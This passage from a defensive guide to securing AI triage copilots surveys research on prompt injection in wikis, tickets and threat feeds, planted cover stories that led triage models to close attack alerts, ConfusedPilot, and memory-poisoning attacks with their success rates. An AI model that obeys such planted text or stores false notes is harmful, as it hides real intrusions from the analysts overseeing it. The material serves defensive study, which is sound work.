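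Next, the software compares the value with a list of known-good services. MISP comes with warning lists of values that often cause false alarms, such as the addresses of public DNS resolvers. The team should add its own suppliers and the services its staff use every day. The software should hold a matching entry for review rather than delete it, since attackers also store files on reputable cloud services. This check helps catch false listings but can't detect that someone has had a malicious domain removed from a feed.

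The team also has to set expiry dates, because producers almost never do. It might start with two weeks for an internet address, which can change owner quickly, and three months for a domain, then adjust both based on how many old entries cause false alarms. An expired entry should return "listed until this date", not "clean".

By default, the copilot should receive only the structured fields and the source details the software has recorded. The software has to check these fields too, because an attacker chooses some of their contents. A domain name can have up to 253 characters, enough for a short sentence, and a web address can be far longer. The software can match the full value against the logs and give the copilot only the registered domain. The confidence field, when a producer fills it in, is covered later with source grading.

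Leaving out free text loses useful information. Jin and colleagues found that 98% of the STIX 2 indicators with information on the method of attack had it only in the description. One compromise is to use ordinary software to search the description for names from a fixed list of malware and attack techniques, and pass on only the names it finds. A similar keyword method used by Jin and colleagues was 87% accurate in a check of 100 descriptions. This filter blocks all sentences, but it can still pass on a wrong malware name.

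If an analyst wants the original text, the copilot can show it separately, labeled with the contributor's account and the words "unverified claim". The label should stay with the text if the copilot later quotes it in a case summary. It helps remind people more than it protects the model from being misled, so the earlier rule against closing an alert mainly on the basis of an unreviewed page should cover this text too.

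### The same entry with and without its comment

Suppose a sharing platform lists the laptop's domain with the fields in the first table. Three days later, another account comments that the listing is a mistake and that the domain delivers updates for a payroll program. One engine on VirusTotal flags the domain.

If the copilot receives everything, it sees an anonymous accusation, one detection out of dozens, and a comment that explains both the traffic and why it came from the accounts department. No other source mentions the domain, so the copilot cannot check the comment elsewhere. It may well close the alert as a false positive and cite the platform. Anyone with an account there could have written the comment, including the person who registered the domain.

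If the copilot receives only the checked fields, it is told that an unnamed contributor listed the domain on 5 October, that the basis for the listing is unknown, and that the domain is not on the company's supplier list. These facts don't justify closing the alert or blocking the domain. The copilot checks the logs again, finds nothing that settles the matter, and passes the case to an analyst. The analyst can then open the comment and treat it as a lead by calling the payroll provider on a number already on file.

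A call to check the comment takes a few minutes. If the comment is false, the call stops a real attack from being filed as harmless. If it is true, an attacker or a careless contributor has probably got a genuine supplier listed in the feed, and automatically blocking every new entry would have cut off the payroll software.

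## When an intruder edits wikis, runbooks and tickets

Companies often check outside claims against their own records, such as a supplier list or a wiki page of approved software. This check is unreliable if an intruder can edit those records. In many companies most employees can change a wiki page, so an intruder who takes over one ordinary account can change it too.

### Why copilots trust internal documents

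Companies have good reason to prefer their own documents, since outsiders don't know which tools they have approved. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, includes a test assistant that works for an invented company. The assistant is told to rank internal records above anything from vendors or clients, because the company maintains those records and outsiders can't edit its system data. The rule is sensible for settling a dispute between two vendors, but it fails once an outsider logs in as an employee, because the intruder's text then gets the higher rank.

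Microsoft now offers a similar ranking. Microsoft's *MC1310687* (2026), a notice to administrators from May, describes a feature called Authoritative Sites, which lets administrators mark SharePoint sites as trusted. Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, then gives their content priority, and users may see the label "From your organization" beside it. The feature leaves permissions unchanged, so the label can appear beside text written by anyone who can edit the site. According to Microsoft, administrators can mark whole sites but not single pages. On a site with many editors, the label is therefore weak evidence that a page can be trusted.

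### Three edits

A runbook for connections to new domains might tell analysts to find the program responsible, identify the domain's owner, and sign the user out if neither is clear. If an intruder adds a line listing such connections as expected on accounts machines, the copilot retrieves that line for every alert of the same type, so it affects laptops the intruder hasn't reached yet. The line may also lead the copilot to stop looking up who owns the domain. An injection filter has trouble catching it because a runbook consists of instructions the copilot is supposed to follow.

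Some assistants also help write runbooks. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) connected an agent to a software application's design documents and runbooks and had it suggest runbook edits after incidents. If a team had mistaken an intruder's activity for normal behaviour, an agent like this could itself propose a line describing that activity as normal, and a busy reviewer might accept it.

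The second edit is to a wiki page of approved tools. Intruders often use the same remote-control programs as IT departments. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory on a criminal group, lists TeamViewer, AnyDesk and Tailscale among the group's tools and notes that their use alone doesn't indicate an attack. To recognize legitimate use, a copilot needs to know whether the company approved the program and the server it connects to, and a wiki page may be the only record of that. An intruder who adds a server to the page makes it look approved. In Park and colleagues' terms, the claim that the server is approved looks like level 1 because the copilot can check it against company documents, but the document it checks is the one the intruder changed.

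The third edit creates a precedent. A copilot may search closed tickets for cases like the current one and find a benign verdict with a plausible reason. An intruder with a stolen account can open and close such a ticket, or comment on a real one. The intruder can also set off a minor alert, wait for the team to close it as harmless, and then do the same thing again with worse intent.

Simulated attacks in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* suggest that a claimed approval can lead a triage model to dismiss an attack. An attacking model wrote text into log fields that an intruder controls, saw only the verdict, and tried again. Direct orders to the triage model almost never worked, but cover stories did, including claims that a team had approved the activity and references to a ticket number. Google's cheaper Gemini flash-lite model closed 19 of 46 attack cases with no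 planted text, and the stories led it to close 56% of the other 27 within eight attempts. The stronger Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 cases with no planted text and 17% of the rest after one story, and allowing up to four attempts did not raise that figure. A copilot that looked up the ticket number would catch an invented ticket, but not one that the intruder had opened from an employee's account.

### ConfusedPilot

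Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and the security company Symmetry Systems tested Microsoft 365 Copilot on files stored in SharePoint (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024, *ConfusedPilot*). They showed that an employee could corrupt the assistant's answers by saving a document and sharing it with colleagues, without access to anyone else's files.

In the main example from RoyChowdhury and colleagues, a sales manager wrote a report in which jacket sales rose, and a saleswoman saved a fake report in which they fell. When the sales director asked about jacket sales, Copilot presented both reports with links, so the conflict was visible. The two links are swapped in the printed answer, which may be an error by Copilot or by the researchers. RoyChowdhury and colleagues count this as a failed attack, and it fits the finding by Park and colleagues that competing evidence weakens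 a false claim.

The researchers then added a sentence to the fake report claiming precedence over all other documents. Copilot now gave only the false account, wherever the sentence appeared in the document. When they added another sentence forbidding citation on privacy grounds, Copilot also dropped the link, so the director couldn't see who had written the source. In a third version, a note marked the fake report as confidential. Copilot then refused to answer the question, so the director could no longer reach the genuine report through it.

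The added sentences were prompt injections. RoyChowdhury and colleagues suggest separating instructions from documents, but point out that a strict separation would stop an assistant from following a tutorial even when the user wants it to.

Planted documents took effect in 74 seconds (one fake among 100 genuine documents on the subject) to 406 seconds (50 fakes among 500). They took longer to work when the attacker could open only half of the genuine documents, but still worked.

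Copilot kept using a deleted fake until it next updated its index, which took about 42 seconds on average. The delay was about 74 seconds when the researchers removed the false text but kept the file, and up to three minutes for genuine documents. During that time the answer carried a dead link. The delay would be longer in a copilot that re-indexes its wiki once a night. If somebody copied the false answer into a new document before the index updated, the claim would remain after the original was gone.

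The evidence consists of sample conversations and timings, without success rates. The researchers tested only added documents, which had to compete with the true ones. An intruder who edits the genuine page removes the true version, and probably doesn't need to add a sentence claiming that the page takes precedence. The copilot then retrieves a single page with the right title, from the right place, with nothing to contradict it.

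### What vendors changed

In *ConfusedPilot*, Symmetry's own account of the work, Mandy (2024) writes that Microsoft contacted the researchers after they demonstrated the attack at the hacker conference DEF CON, but names no resulting change to Copilot. Mandy recommends restricting who can upload and edit documents, auditing them for unexpected changes, and having people review important answers. Mandy also recommends the type of data-security software that Symmetry sells.

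Later researchers who tested workplace assistants mostly tried to steal data. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that exposed information in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw and that customers were unaffected. A year later it patched another such flaw, SearchLeak (McCann, 2026, *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*). PromptArmor tested Atlassian's assistant Rovo, which works with the company's ticket system, Jira, and its wiki, Confluence. Planted text made Rovo send the contents of tickets and documents to an outside website. When the user reopened the chat, it showed ordinary suggestions and no trace of the theft.

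Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a 2026 account of attacks on Microsoft's assistants, argues that most mitigations aim to stop data leaving because that is the only part vendors can realistically enforce. These mitigations do little against a false wiki page, because the attacker succeeds if the copilot relies on the page and closes the alert, even if no data leaves the company. The later patches are therefore weak evidence that a ConfusedPilot-style document would fail today.

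### Reading is documented, editing isn't

Scattered Spider extorts money from large companies, often by stealing their data. The FBI and six partner agencies in the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain updated their advisory on the group in July 2025. The group's members phone help desks, pose as employees and persuade staff to reset passwords. They also buy stolen passwords. Once inside, they look for SharePoint sites, instructions for remote access and documents on where the company stores credentials.

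The group also often searches Slack, Teams and company e-mail for discussion of its own intrusion. Its members frequently join the calls on which defenders plan their response, sometimes using newly created accounts backed by fake social media profiles. An intruder with this much access could learn which runbook the team follows and which explanations it accepts.

The advisory's account of these searches describes members reading and listening, but includes no case of one altering a document. ConfusedPilot was a laboratory test, so neither source establishes that an intruder has edited internal documents to mislead a copilot. Such an edit could have happened without becoming public.

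On a wiki that all staff can edit, an intruder who can read a page needs little more technical effort to change it. Editing is riskier than reading, though, because the page's version history records the change with a date and an account name. A group that plans to copy data and leave within days probably has little reason to take that risk, but an intruder who wants to stay for months has more to gain from a false entry.

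An intruder who spoke on a recorded incident call could put a false explanation into the company's records without editing anything, in a transcript with the incident's name in its title. Microsoft 365 Copilot draws on meeting transcripts as well as files and e-mails, according to *AI in the Enterprise* (2026). A team should keep transcripts of incident calls out of the copilot's corpus unless somebody has checked who attended.

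### Tickets that outsiders open

An attacker can add text to some internal records without breaking in. For example, a help desk accepts messages from customers and suppliers, so its ticket queue brings text from the internet into the company's own records.

Cato Networks (2025) demonstrated this on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product. An outsider submitted a ticket containing hidden instructions, and an employee then asked an AI tool to process it. The tool acted with the employee's access rights, so the outsider could copy internal data into the ticket or change internal records. The support engineer "acted as a proxy", as the researchers put it in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*. Snyk (2025) describes a similar finding by Zenity Labs, which used instructions injected through a support ticket to steer the coding agent Cursor. Both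 were demonstrations by security companies. For a security copilot, changing records is a greater concern than leaking data, because a tool that can change them could copy an outsider's claim onto a wiki page.

A false claim can also get in without any instruction. Suppose somebody posing as the payroll provider writes to the help desk that its updates will now come from a new domain. An employee thanks the sender and closes the ticket, and nobody at the company checks the claim. Weeks later the copilot finds a resolved ticket in the company's own system, with a polite staff reply, that links the domain to the payroll provider.

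### Choosing what the copilot may read and believe

A team can leave most of the wiki out of the retrieval corpus. Runbooks with a named owner and few editors belong in it, while personal pages, chat archives and help-desk queues usually don't. The copilot should look up approved software in the system that installs it and suppliers in the purchasing system, because fewer people can write to those systems. Cutting the corpus this far can exclude the true explanation for odd traffic, which is often in an engineer's rough notes. As with unreviewed web pages, the copilot can link to such notes but not base a verdict on them. Changes to Microsoft's trusted sites list can take up to 72 hours to appear, so if an intruder has edited a page on a trusted site, the team should take the page down rather than rely on removing the site from the list.

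A copilot should use a closed ticket as a precedent for how to investigate, but not for the answer. If an analyst settled an earlier alert by finding the browser extension in the software inventory, the copilot can repeat that check for the new alert. If the ticket records only "known issue, closed", the copilot has no check to repeat and should disregard it. Text from an outside requester should stay labelled as theirs even after staff close the ticket.

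The copilot should also show which account last changed the passage it relies on, and when. The date of the whole page can mislead, because a later spelling correction makes every line look new. In the laptop's case, a line naming a nine-day-old domain as a payroll server is almost certainly recent, whether an honest colleague or an intruder wrote it. A recent date doesn't prove the line false, but it lets the analyst see that the explanation appeared at about the same time as the traffic. A team might flag every passage changed in the past 30 days, but a patient intruder can wait that long, so some claims need confirmation whatever their age.

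| Claim in a document | Who should confirm it |
|---|---|
| The company approved this server or remote-control program | The person responsible for the software inventory |
| This behaviour is expected on certain machines | The runbook's owner and the manager of the staff who use the machines |
| A supplier has moved to a new domain | The supplier, through the contact in the contract |
| A planned security test caused the alert | The person who commissioned the test |

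The analyst should phone, again using a number already on file. A chat message isn't enough, because an intruder may control the owner's account.

Some alerts should reach an analyst whatever the documents contain. In the full system that *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes, alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more skip the model. The score comes from monitoring signals, so a line on a wiki page can't lower it directly. Of 127 simulated attacks that the system detected, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. When an attacker planted cover stories in seven of the remaining cases, the model closed two of the targeted alerts, but other alerts kept both attacks in the analysts' queue. Seven cases is a small sample, and in three further simulations the model lost four attacks without any planted text.

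In the laptop case, suppose the wiki page on payroll software lists the domain, and that it was added six days ago. The analyst phones the colleague whose account made the change, and she says she hasn't opened the page since the spring. This rules out a legitimate edit and means somebody else has been using her account for at least six days.

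## Deciding what an agent may store in memory

A team that lets a copilot keep notes has to decide what the copilot may save. An edited wiki page has a version history, but an agent's own notes often don't show where the information came from, and the source may have been an attacker. If the copilot saves a web page's false claim about the laptop's domain, it may rely on that note in the next investigation without opening the page.

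### From one session to the next

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle that most memory systems follow. In slightly simplified notation, the system updates its memory M when session t ends, and fetches notes before the session starts:

M(t) = U(M(t−1), S(t))

C(t) = R(M(t−1), Q(t))

S is the session record, Q is the new request, and C is the set of notes the system adds to the prompt. U is everything the system does when it writes to memory, and R is its search. S includes the results of the agent's lookups, so text from a web page or an e-mail goes into U along with the user's own words.

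The system then picks out what to keep. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four events that lead to a note:

- A text tells the agent to remember something, and the model treats it as a command.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save whatever seems relevant, which leaves the choice to the model.
- The conversation grows too long or ends, and the system summarises it. A claim that appears several times looks important, so it survives the summary.
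- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including any step that an attacker's page suggested. Each later run that ends without an error reinforces the procedure.

Next, the system may merge the new note with older ones or replace an older note with it, so a false note can displace a true one. Dash and colleagues point out that systems typically store whatever the model decides to save without a further check. Before the next task, some systems search for the notes most similar to the request, and others put every stored note in the prompt.

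When an agent rewrites information as a memory note, it can drop the source, so that "An outside sender says this domain belongs to our supplier" becomes "this domain belongs to our supplier". *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a help-desk agent that reads a log entry in which an outside address claims that a user named Bob is an administrator. The agent gives Bob administrator rights and notes that he has them, and a later session trusts him because of the note. By then Bob does have those rights, so checking the note against the system would confirm it.

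An agent can also attribute a true statement to the wrong person. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack in which a post truthfully reports what its publisher's user prefers, and the agent reading it stores this as its own user's preference. A copilot might similarly read that another company has approved a remote-control program and record only that the program is approved.

An injected instruction has to be in the prompt each time it takes effect, whereas an attacker only has to get a false note into memory once. The note can also multiply, because when an agent acts on it, the system may write more notes from the record of that session. When the attacker had tailored the text to A-MEM, one of five memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested, such later copies were present in 63% of the sessions that fetched poisoned notes.

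### Attacks that need access to the store or the agent

AgentPoison, which Chen, Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, assumes that the attacker can write directly to the memory store. The attacker plants examples there and searches for a short trigger phrase that makes the agent retrieve them whenever a request contains it. The model then imitates the examples. For a security team, such an attacker would be an insider or an intruder with an administrator's account.

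The attack works much less well through conversation. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a conversational version on personal, medical and financial agents. The attack succeeded in 43% to 72% of tests when the store kept text word for word. On three systems that extract facts before saving, it succeeded in at most 31% of tests, and on two of those in at most 2%. The extraction step discarded the trigger, reworded it, or stored it apart from the false claim.

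MINJA, an attack published in 2025, needs only an ordinary user account on an agent whose memory several people share. The attacker asks normal-looking questions that contain a false connection, then shortens them step by step until the stored record looks routine. Its developers, Dong, Xu and colleagues, reported that the agent stored over 95% of the malicious records and the attack succeeded in over 70% of tests on most datasets.

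Those experiments used nearly empty memories. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. The attacker wanted a question about one patient to return another patient's data. The researchers tried 50 wordings of the false connection between the two patients. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of tests on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on a small Llama model. After the researchers added six legitimate notes, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to about 7% and 0%.

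When the agent fetched ten notes instead of three, the rates rose to 38% and 27%, because the false notes no longer had to rank so high. The experiment used one pair of patients and one question, and ranked notes by how few characters had to change to turn one question into another. That method favours notes that mention only the right patient, so other search methods may give less protection.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that a hospital's large store of records would make the attack much harder. This holds only if the store contains genuine notes on the subject the attacker chooses. A copilot has no earlier notes on a nine-day-old domain, so the attacker also has an information monopoly in its memory.

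### Poison in what the agent reads

An outsider without an account can put text in a document, e-mail or web page that the agent will process. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) gave six models documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, paired with 700 false notes written from one reusable template. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of false notes about the user's preferences and beliefs and 91.5% of those meant to change an agent's actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%. All the rates were lower when a separate program chose what to save, though GPT-5.5's were still 75.0% and 46.5%.

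The researchers then tested what happened in a new conversation without the document. A false note has an effect only if three things happen, so the chances multiply:

P(effect) = P(stored) × P(fetched, if stored) × P(used, if fetched)

When the notes were about actions and the later request was on a related subject, multiplying the rates of storing, fetching and acting on a note gives about 69% for GPT-5.5 (0.915 × 0.96 × 0.79) and about 4% for Sonnet (0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60). Measured from start to finish, the attacks succeeded 3% to 66% of the time, depending on the model. Sonnet's advantage comes almost entirely from refusing to store the notes, since it still acted on 60% of those it received. When the later request was on an unrelated subject, the system fetched the note only 13% to 18% of the time.

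Dash and colleagues compared two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 test cases with the same underlying model. OpenClaw stored the false note in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Once stored, the note influenced a related later session in 17% of cases for OpenClaw and 65% for Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives a combined rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw checks its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The gap in storage was widest for false facts that contained no command, of which OpenClaw stored 8% and Hermes 65%.

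In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) gave five memory systems a simulated week of office work, then sent e-mails and calendar invitations that contained false information or harmful requests. On average, the systems stored 98% of the malicious content, and about 60% of the attacks changed the agent's later behaviour.

Wang and colleagues designed their attack to survive the extraction that defeated AgentPoison. They made the trigger look like a proper name, because models tend to keep names unchanged when they rewrite text, and put it in the same sentence as the false claim so that the two would stay together. A single poisoned note among 2,000 legitimate ones succeeded in 77% to 95% of requests containing the trigger. An attacker targeting a security copilot may not need to invent a name, because the alert already contains the domain they registered.

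### Why the figures differ

The studies measure different things, so the percentages in the last column of this table are not directly comparable.

| Study | Agents tested | False notes stored | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw and Hermes, one model | 34% and 67% | 17% and 65% of related sessions, where stored |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Six models that manage their own memory | 6.5% to 99.8% | 42% to 89% of related sessions, where fetched |
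| Torres and colleagues | Five memory systems, four models | About 98% | About 60% of attacks |
| Wang and colleagues | Three memory systems that extract facts | 91% to 100% | 77% to 95% of requests with the trigger |
| Yang and colleagues | Five memory systems, text not tailored to the system | 61% to 99% | 8% to 21% of all later tasks |

The highest storage rates come largely from systems that save almost everything. In the tests by Torres and colleagues, every system stored all of the attacks except the two that transform content before saving it. One of these, Mem0, was also the outlier in *MemoryDojo*, at 61%.

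The way a claim arrives also affects whether an agent stores it. Wang and colleagues found that fact-extracting systems saved 87% to 100% of false claims sent without a trigger, while OpenClaw saved 8% of plain false facts. The fact-extracting systems received the claims through conversation, which they are built to record. In many of the OpenClaw cases, the claim was in a block of text that the agent had instructions to treat as untrusted.

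The results on existing memory seem to conflict most. Six genuine notes almost stopped MINJA, yet Wang and colleagues' poisoned note still ranked first more than 95% of the time among as many as 7,000 ordinary ones, because none of those contained its trigger. In *MemoryDojo*, about 50 earlier conversations weakened the attack on all five systems and reduced it to zero on one, Letta. That experiment also mixed different kinds of task, so its figures aren't comparable with the last row of the table. On another system, Memora, only 5% of later tasks showed the attacker's behaviour, but 45% of runs showed it at least once. The second figure matters more for an agent that closes alerts, since the attacker may need only one wrong closure.

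### Cases outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant notes in AI assistants' memory for commercial gain. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported links that open an assistant with a request already filled in, often behind a button offering a summary. The request also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft called this AI recommendation poisoning and counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies. The count covers attempts, not how many assistants kept the note. In a security copilot, a note that one vendor's reports are especially reliable would affect many later investigations.

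Cisco's researchers demonstrated MemoryTrap, an attack on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It compromised the agent's stored memory, so the effect carried over into later sessions. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each assistant saved the false note in 24 of 25 cases. They had chosen attacks that already worked in their experiments, so the results show that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

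Practitioners said in late 2026 that they had not seen broad criminal use of memory poisoning. This is only partly reassuring, because a wrong answer caused by a note stored weeks earlier looks much like an ordinary mistake, and few teams are likely to trace it to the note.

### How far this applies to security copilots

None of the experiments above used an agent that triages alerts. The closest case is an example in *MemSentry* (2026), which proposes a defence. In it, a SOC agent receives an outside message telling it to remember that traffic from a certain address belongs to an approved security test. The example shows what a harmful note could look like, but not whether a working copilot would store it.

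Security work probably makes the attack easier. A copilot reads phishing e-mails, attackers' web pages and log fields, so it processes hostile text far more often than an office assistant does. The attacker can also predict the later request, because the next alert will name the same domain or program. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, related requests retrieved the false note at least 90% of the time. The note could even change which evidence the copilot looks for. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an attack that used three planted notes to bias an agent's choice of tools and succeeded in up to 85.9% of tests.

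Other features should make memory poisoning harder. A copilot can check many claims against logs that outsiders don't control, and a product may accept notes only from analysts, as Microsoft's phishing agent does with its lessons. Analysts' notes carry their own risks, which are covered in the discussion of learning from verdicts. The models have also changed since some of these tests, and a newer one may store less or follow instructions more faithfully.

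A team can test its own copilot across sessions, as *MemSecBench* (2026) does with general agents. The tester places a harmless false claim in something the copilot reads, then starts a new session with an ordinary alert. The test should record separately whether the claim entered memory, whether the copilot fetched it, whether it influenced the investigation, and whether the verdict changed. If the copilot stored the claim but didn't use it, a different alert might still lead it to do so.

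### Which notes to allow

Restricting what the agent may save has the best support in the measurements. Dash and colleagues recommend a precise list of what the agent may store, rather than a general instruction to save anything relevant, and OpenClaw's more cautious design had far lower rates than Hermes. For a copilot, the list could include the state of an open case and the checks it has already run. It should exclude any statement that a domain, program or behaviour is safe. The copilot can look that up each time in the supplier list or the software inventory, which adds one query per alert.

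Torres and colleagues tested filters that decide which notes an agent may store. In the strictest, a model scores each proposed note on seven points, including its source and whether it could change the agent's behaviour in harmful ways. A second model then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. With three of the four models tested, the filter let in an average of 15% of false notes. Adding a check on notes as the system retrieves them brought the attacks' overall success rate below 12%. With the fourth model, a small Llama, the filter let in 77% of false notes, and the defence depended heavily on the check at retrieval.

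The filter did little harm to the quality of answers. On A-MEM, their similarity to a reference answer, scored from 0 to 1, fell by 0.01 to 0.04 where it fell at all. However, the test covered only one simulated office week and attackers who knew nothing about the filter. An average over many questions can also hide the loss of one important note, such as a record of a supplier's genuine move to a new domain.

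### Keeping facts apart from instructions

A note such as "close alerts of this type" tells the copilot what to do, and belongs in a runbook that a person owns. Even a strict ban on such notes leaves false facts, as the middle version of the filter by Torres and colleagues shows. It saves a note only if both of these conditions hold:

0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4

t × (1 − o) < 0.6

Here u is the note's usefulness, r its reliability, and o how well the system can identify its origin. The value t depends on the type of note, from 1 for an instruction to 0 for a fact. An instruction from an untrusted e-mail with an origin score of 0.2 gives 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8 and fails the second condition. A false fact from the same e-mail gives 0 × 0.8 = 0 and passes. If the model rates the fact as essential but unreliable, the first condition gives 0.6, so the system saves it. A likely example is a false claim that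 an unfamiliar domain belongs to the payroll supplier. In the tests, this version still let in about 70% or more of the false notes with the ChatGPT and Gemini models.

Injection detectors have the same weakness. Dash and colleagues tested four, and the best caught 84% of texts with a visible sign of attack, such as a command, but only 42.5% of those without one. Torres and colleagues found that ChatGPT flagged 85% of messages that gave orders but only 6% of politely worded ones. A team should therefore store a fact as a claim with its source and date, and have the copilot recheck it before relying on it.

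Instructions to the model help, but unevenly. Pulipaka and colleagues told the models not to save notes at the request of outside documents, but GPT-5.5 still saved 95% of the false notes about preferences. Using software to refine the instruction against attacks reduced that rate to 1%, and the models still saved notes when users asked them to. But when the attacker adapted the text to this defence, the rate for another model, Kimi K2.6, rose from 6% to 65%.

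### Setting a lifetime

Memory systems often forget notes that seem unimportant, but this gives little protection because an attacker can make a note look important. Wang and colleagues planted a malicious note, then ran 40 rounds of ordinary conversation. The attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time, whether the system was merging, updating or forgetting notes. Merging also lowered the accuracy of ordinary answers from 93% after ten rounds to 81% after 40, so frequent summarising does harm even without an attacker.

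In *MemoryDojo*, the effect of a false note faded over later sessions in four of the five systems. In Letta, which keeps some notes permanently in the prompt, the note was still affecting around 15% of tasks after more than 30 sessions. A fixed expiry date would limit this without relying on the model's judgement. None of these experiments measured how much useful knowledge an expiry date would lose, so a team has to choose the period itself. Notes on an open case can expire when it closes. For other notes, 30 days is a reasonable start if the copilot can look the information up again.

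The team should also limit how many notes the copilot fetches. In the hospital experiment, the attack succeeded much more often when the copilot fetched ten notes instead of three. A limit may exclude a useful note, so it is safest where the copilot can also consult the original records.

### Confirming a note

Asking the model how much it trusts a note is a poor substitute for verifying the note. Sunil and colleagues added a defence that saves a note only if its trust score is high enough. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidate notes, including legitimate ones, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, all with a perfect score, and 54 of those were malicious. The defence was also supposed to lower trust in notes as they aged, but in a simulated retrieval check it would have removed none of the 82.

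The choice of model for writing notes matters. When Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions from memory, Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded in 88% of tests. In Hermes, where the same model also decided what to save, the attack succeeded in 12%. If a product lets the team choose the two models separately, the more careful one should write the notes.

A person can check a claim against evidence the model never saw, but none of these studies measured how well people do this or how long it takes. A different paper also named *MemPoison* (2026) found that filters let in notes that do harm only when the agent later fetches them together, so anyone reviewing a new note should at least see the existing notes on the same subject.

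The table suggests a starting policy for a copilot. The policy is a judgement based on these results, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Note | May the copilot save it alone? | How long it lasts | Who confirms it | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks run in an open case, with results and dates | Yes, for that case | Until the case closes | Nobody, if the results link to the logs | Some repeated lookups in later cases |
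| An analyst's preferred report format | Yes, if the analyst asks for it directly | Until the analyst changes it | The analyst | Very little |
| A claim that a domain or program is legitimate | No; it saves a link to the official record | The copilot rechecks the record each time | The record's owner | Time on every alert, and facts that no record contains |
| A rule for closing or skipping alerts | No | Until the runbook's next review | The runbook's owner | Faster handling of repeated false alarms |
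| A procedure that worked before | Only as a draft | Until the tools or the runbook change | Someone who reads every step | Automatic improvement between reviews |

In the laptop case, the copilot could note that it searched the supplier list on 5 October and did not find the domain. The note has to include the date because the company may add a genuine supplier the next day. The controls on writing include records of where each note came from and defences with mathematical guarantees, while the clean-up includes searching for notes that are already false. Both are easier if the copilot was never allowed to record that a domain is safe.

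## Learning from analysts' verdicts, in one organisation and across customers

A copilot that is not allowed to record a domain as safe can still learn from an analyst to treat it as safe. Some products turn analysts' corrections into lessons that the copilot applies to later alerts. These lessons come from authorised employees and usually describe real events accurately, so the checks on memory notes do little to stop harmful lessons. An attacker can influence the lessons by choosing what the analysts see.

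### How a correction becomes a lesson

Microsoft documents this process in the most detail. Its phishing agent, now part of the Security Alert Triage Agent, examines e-mails that employees report as suspicious. In most organisations, more than 90% of these reports are false alarms, according to *Announcing Public Preview*, a post on Microsoft's security blog (cristinadagamah, 2025).

An analyst who corrects a verdict explains why in ordinary language and can turn the explanation into a lesson, as described earlier. If the analyst doesn't, Microsoft keeps the explanation only for auditing. The analyst can give feedback only once per alert, and it must concern the e-mail under review. Microsoft recommends specific statements, such as one giving the exact address that a benefits provider's messages must come from, and warns against vague ones, such as saying that any subject line with a positive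 tone is legitimate.

A feedback page lists each explanation, who gave it, the resulting lesson, the date, the alert, and whether the lesson is in use. Only Security Administrators can reject lessons, and they have to do so one at a time. Rejected lessons stay on the page for auditing. Removing the agent deletes all its feedback, so a team investigating a suspicious lesson should copy the page first.

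The documentation describes no second approver for lessons, so an intruder with an analyst's account could save one alone. It describes no expiry date either. If an honest analyst later taught the agent the opposite, the automatic check for conflicts would refuse the new lesson until the analyst reworded it or an administrator rejected the old one.

According to Microsoft's documentation from May 2026, the agent learns from analysts' feedback only on e-mail and collaboration alerts. It also gives verdicts on cloud and identity alerts, but analysts can't teach it lessons from those. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026) reports that an Alert Triage Agent is now generally available in Perception, a platform that Microsoft announced in November. Customers who move to it should check whether the same rules apply.

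Microsoft (2025) says that feedback on its triage agent for insider-risk alerts goes to Microsoft and does not enter the agent's memory. An intruder therefore can't teach the agent directly, but the customer also has no list of lessons to inspect. Palo Alto Networks claims in *Don’t Get Reeled In* that its Cortex product improves with every interaction and learns from analysts' decisions as well as their feedback. If ordinary decisions count, an analyst may teach the system just by closing an alert. Red Canary gives its own phishing analysts an AI triage agent with a feedback loop, so the vendor's staff probably supply most of the corrections. Before buying such a product, a team should ask which actions create a lesson, who can see it, and how to remove it.

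### Harmless events that teach the wrong lesson

An attacker doesn't need an account to influence what an analyst teaches the agent. Suppose the attacker sends employees payslip notices from an unfamiliar domain, with a link to a harmless page. Someone reports one, and the agent calls it phishing. An analyst opens the page on an isolated machine, finds nothing wrong, corrects the verdict, and teaches the agent that payslip notices from this domain are legitimate. A week later, the attacker puts a fake login page behind the same link.

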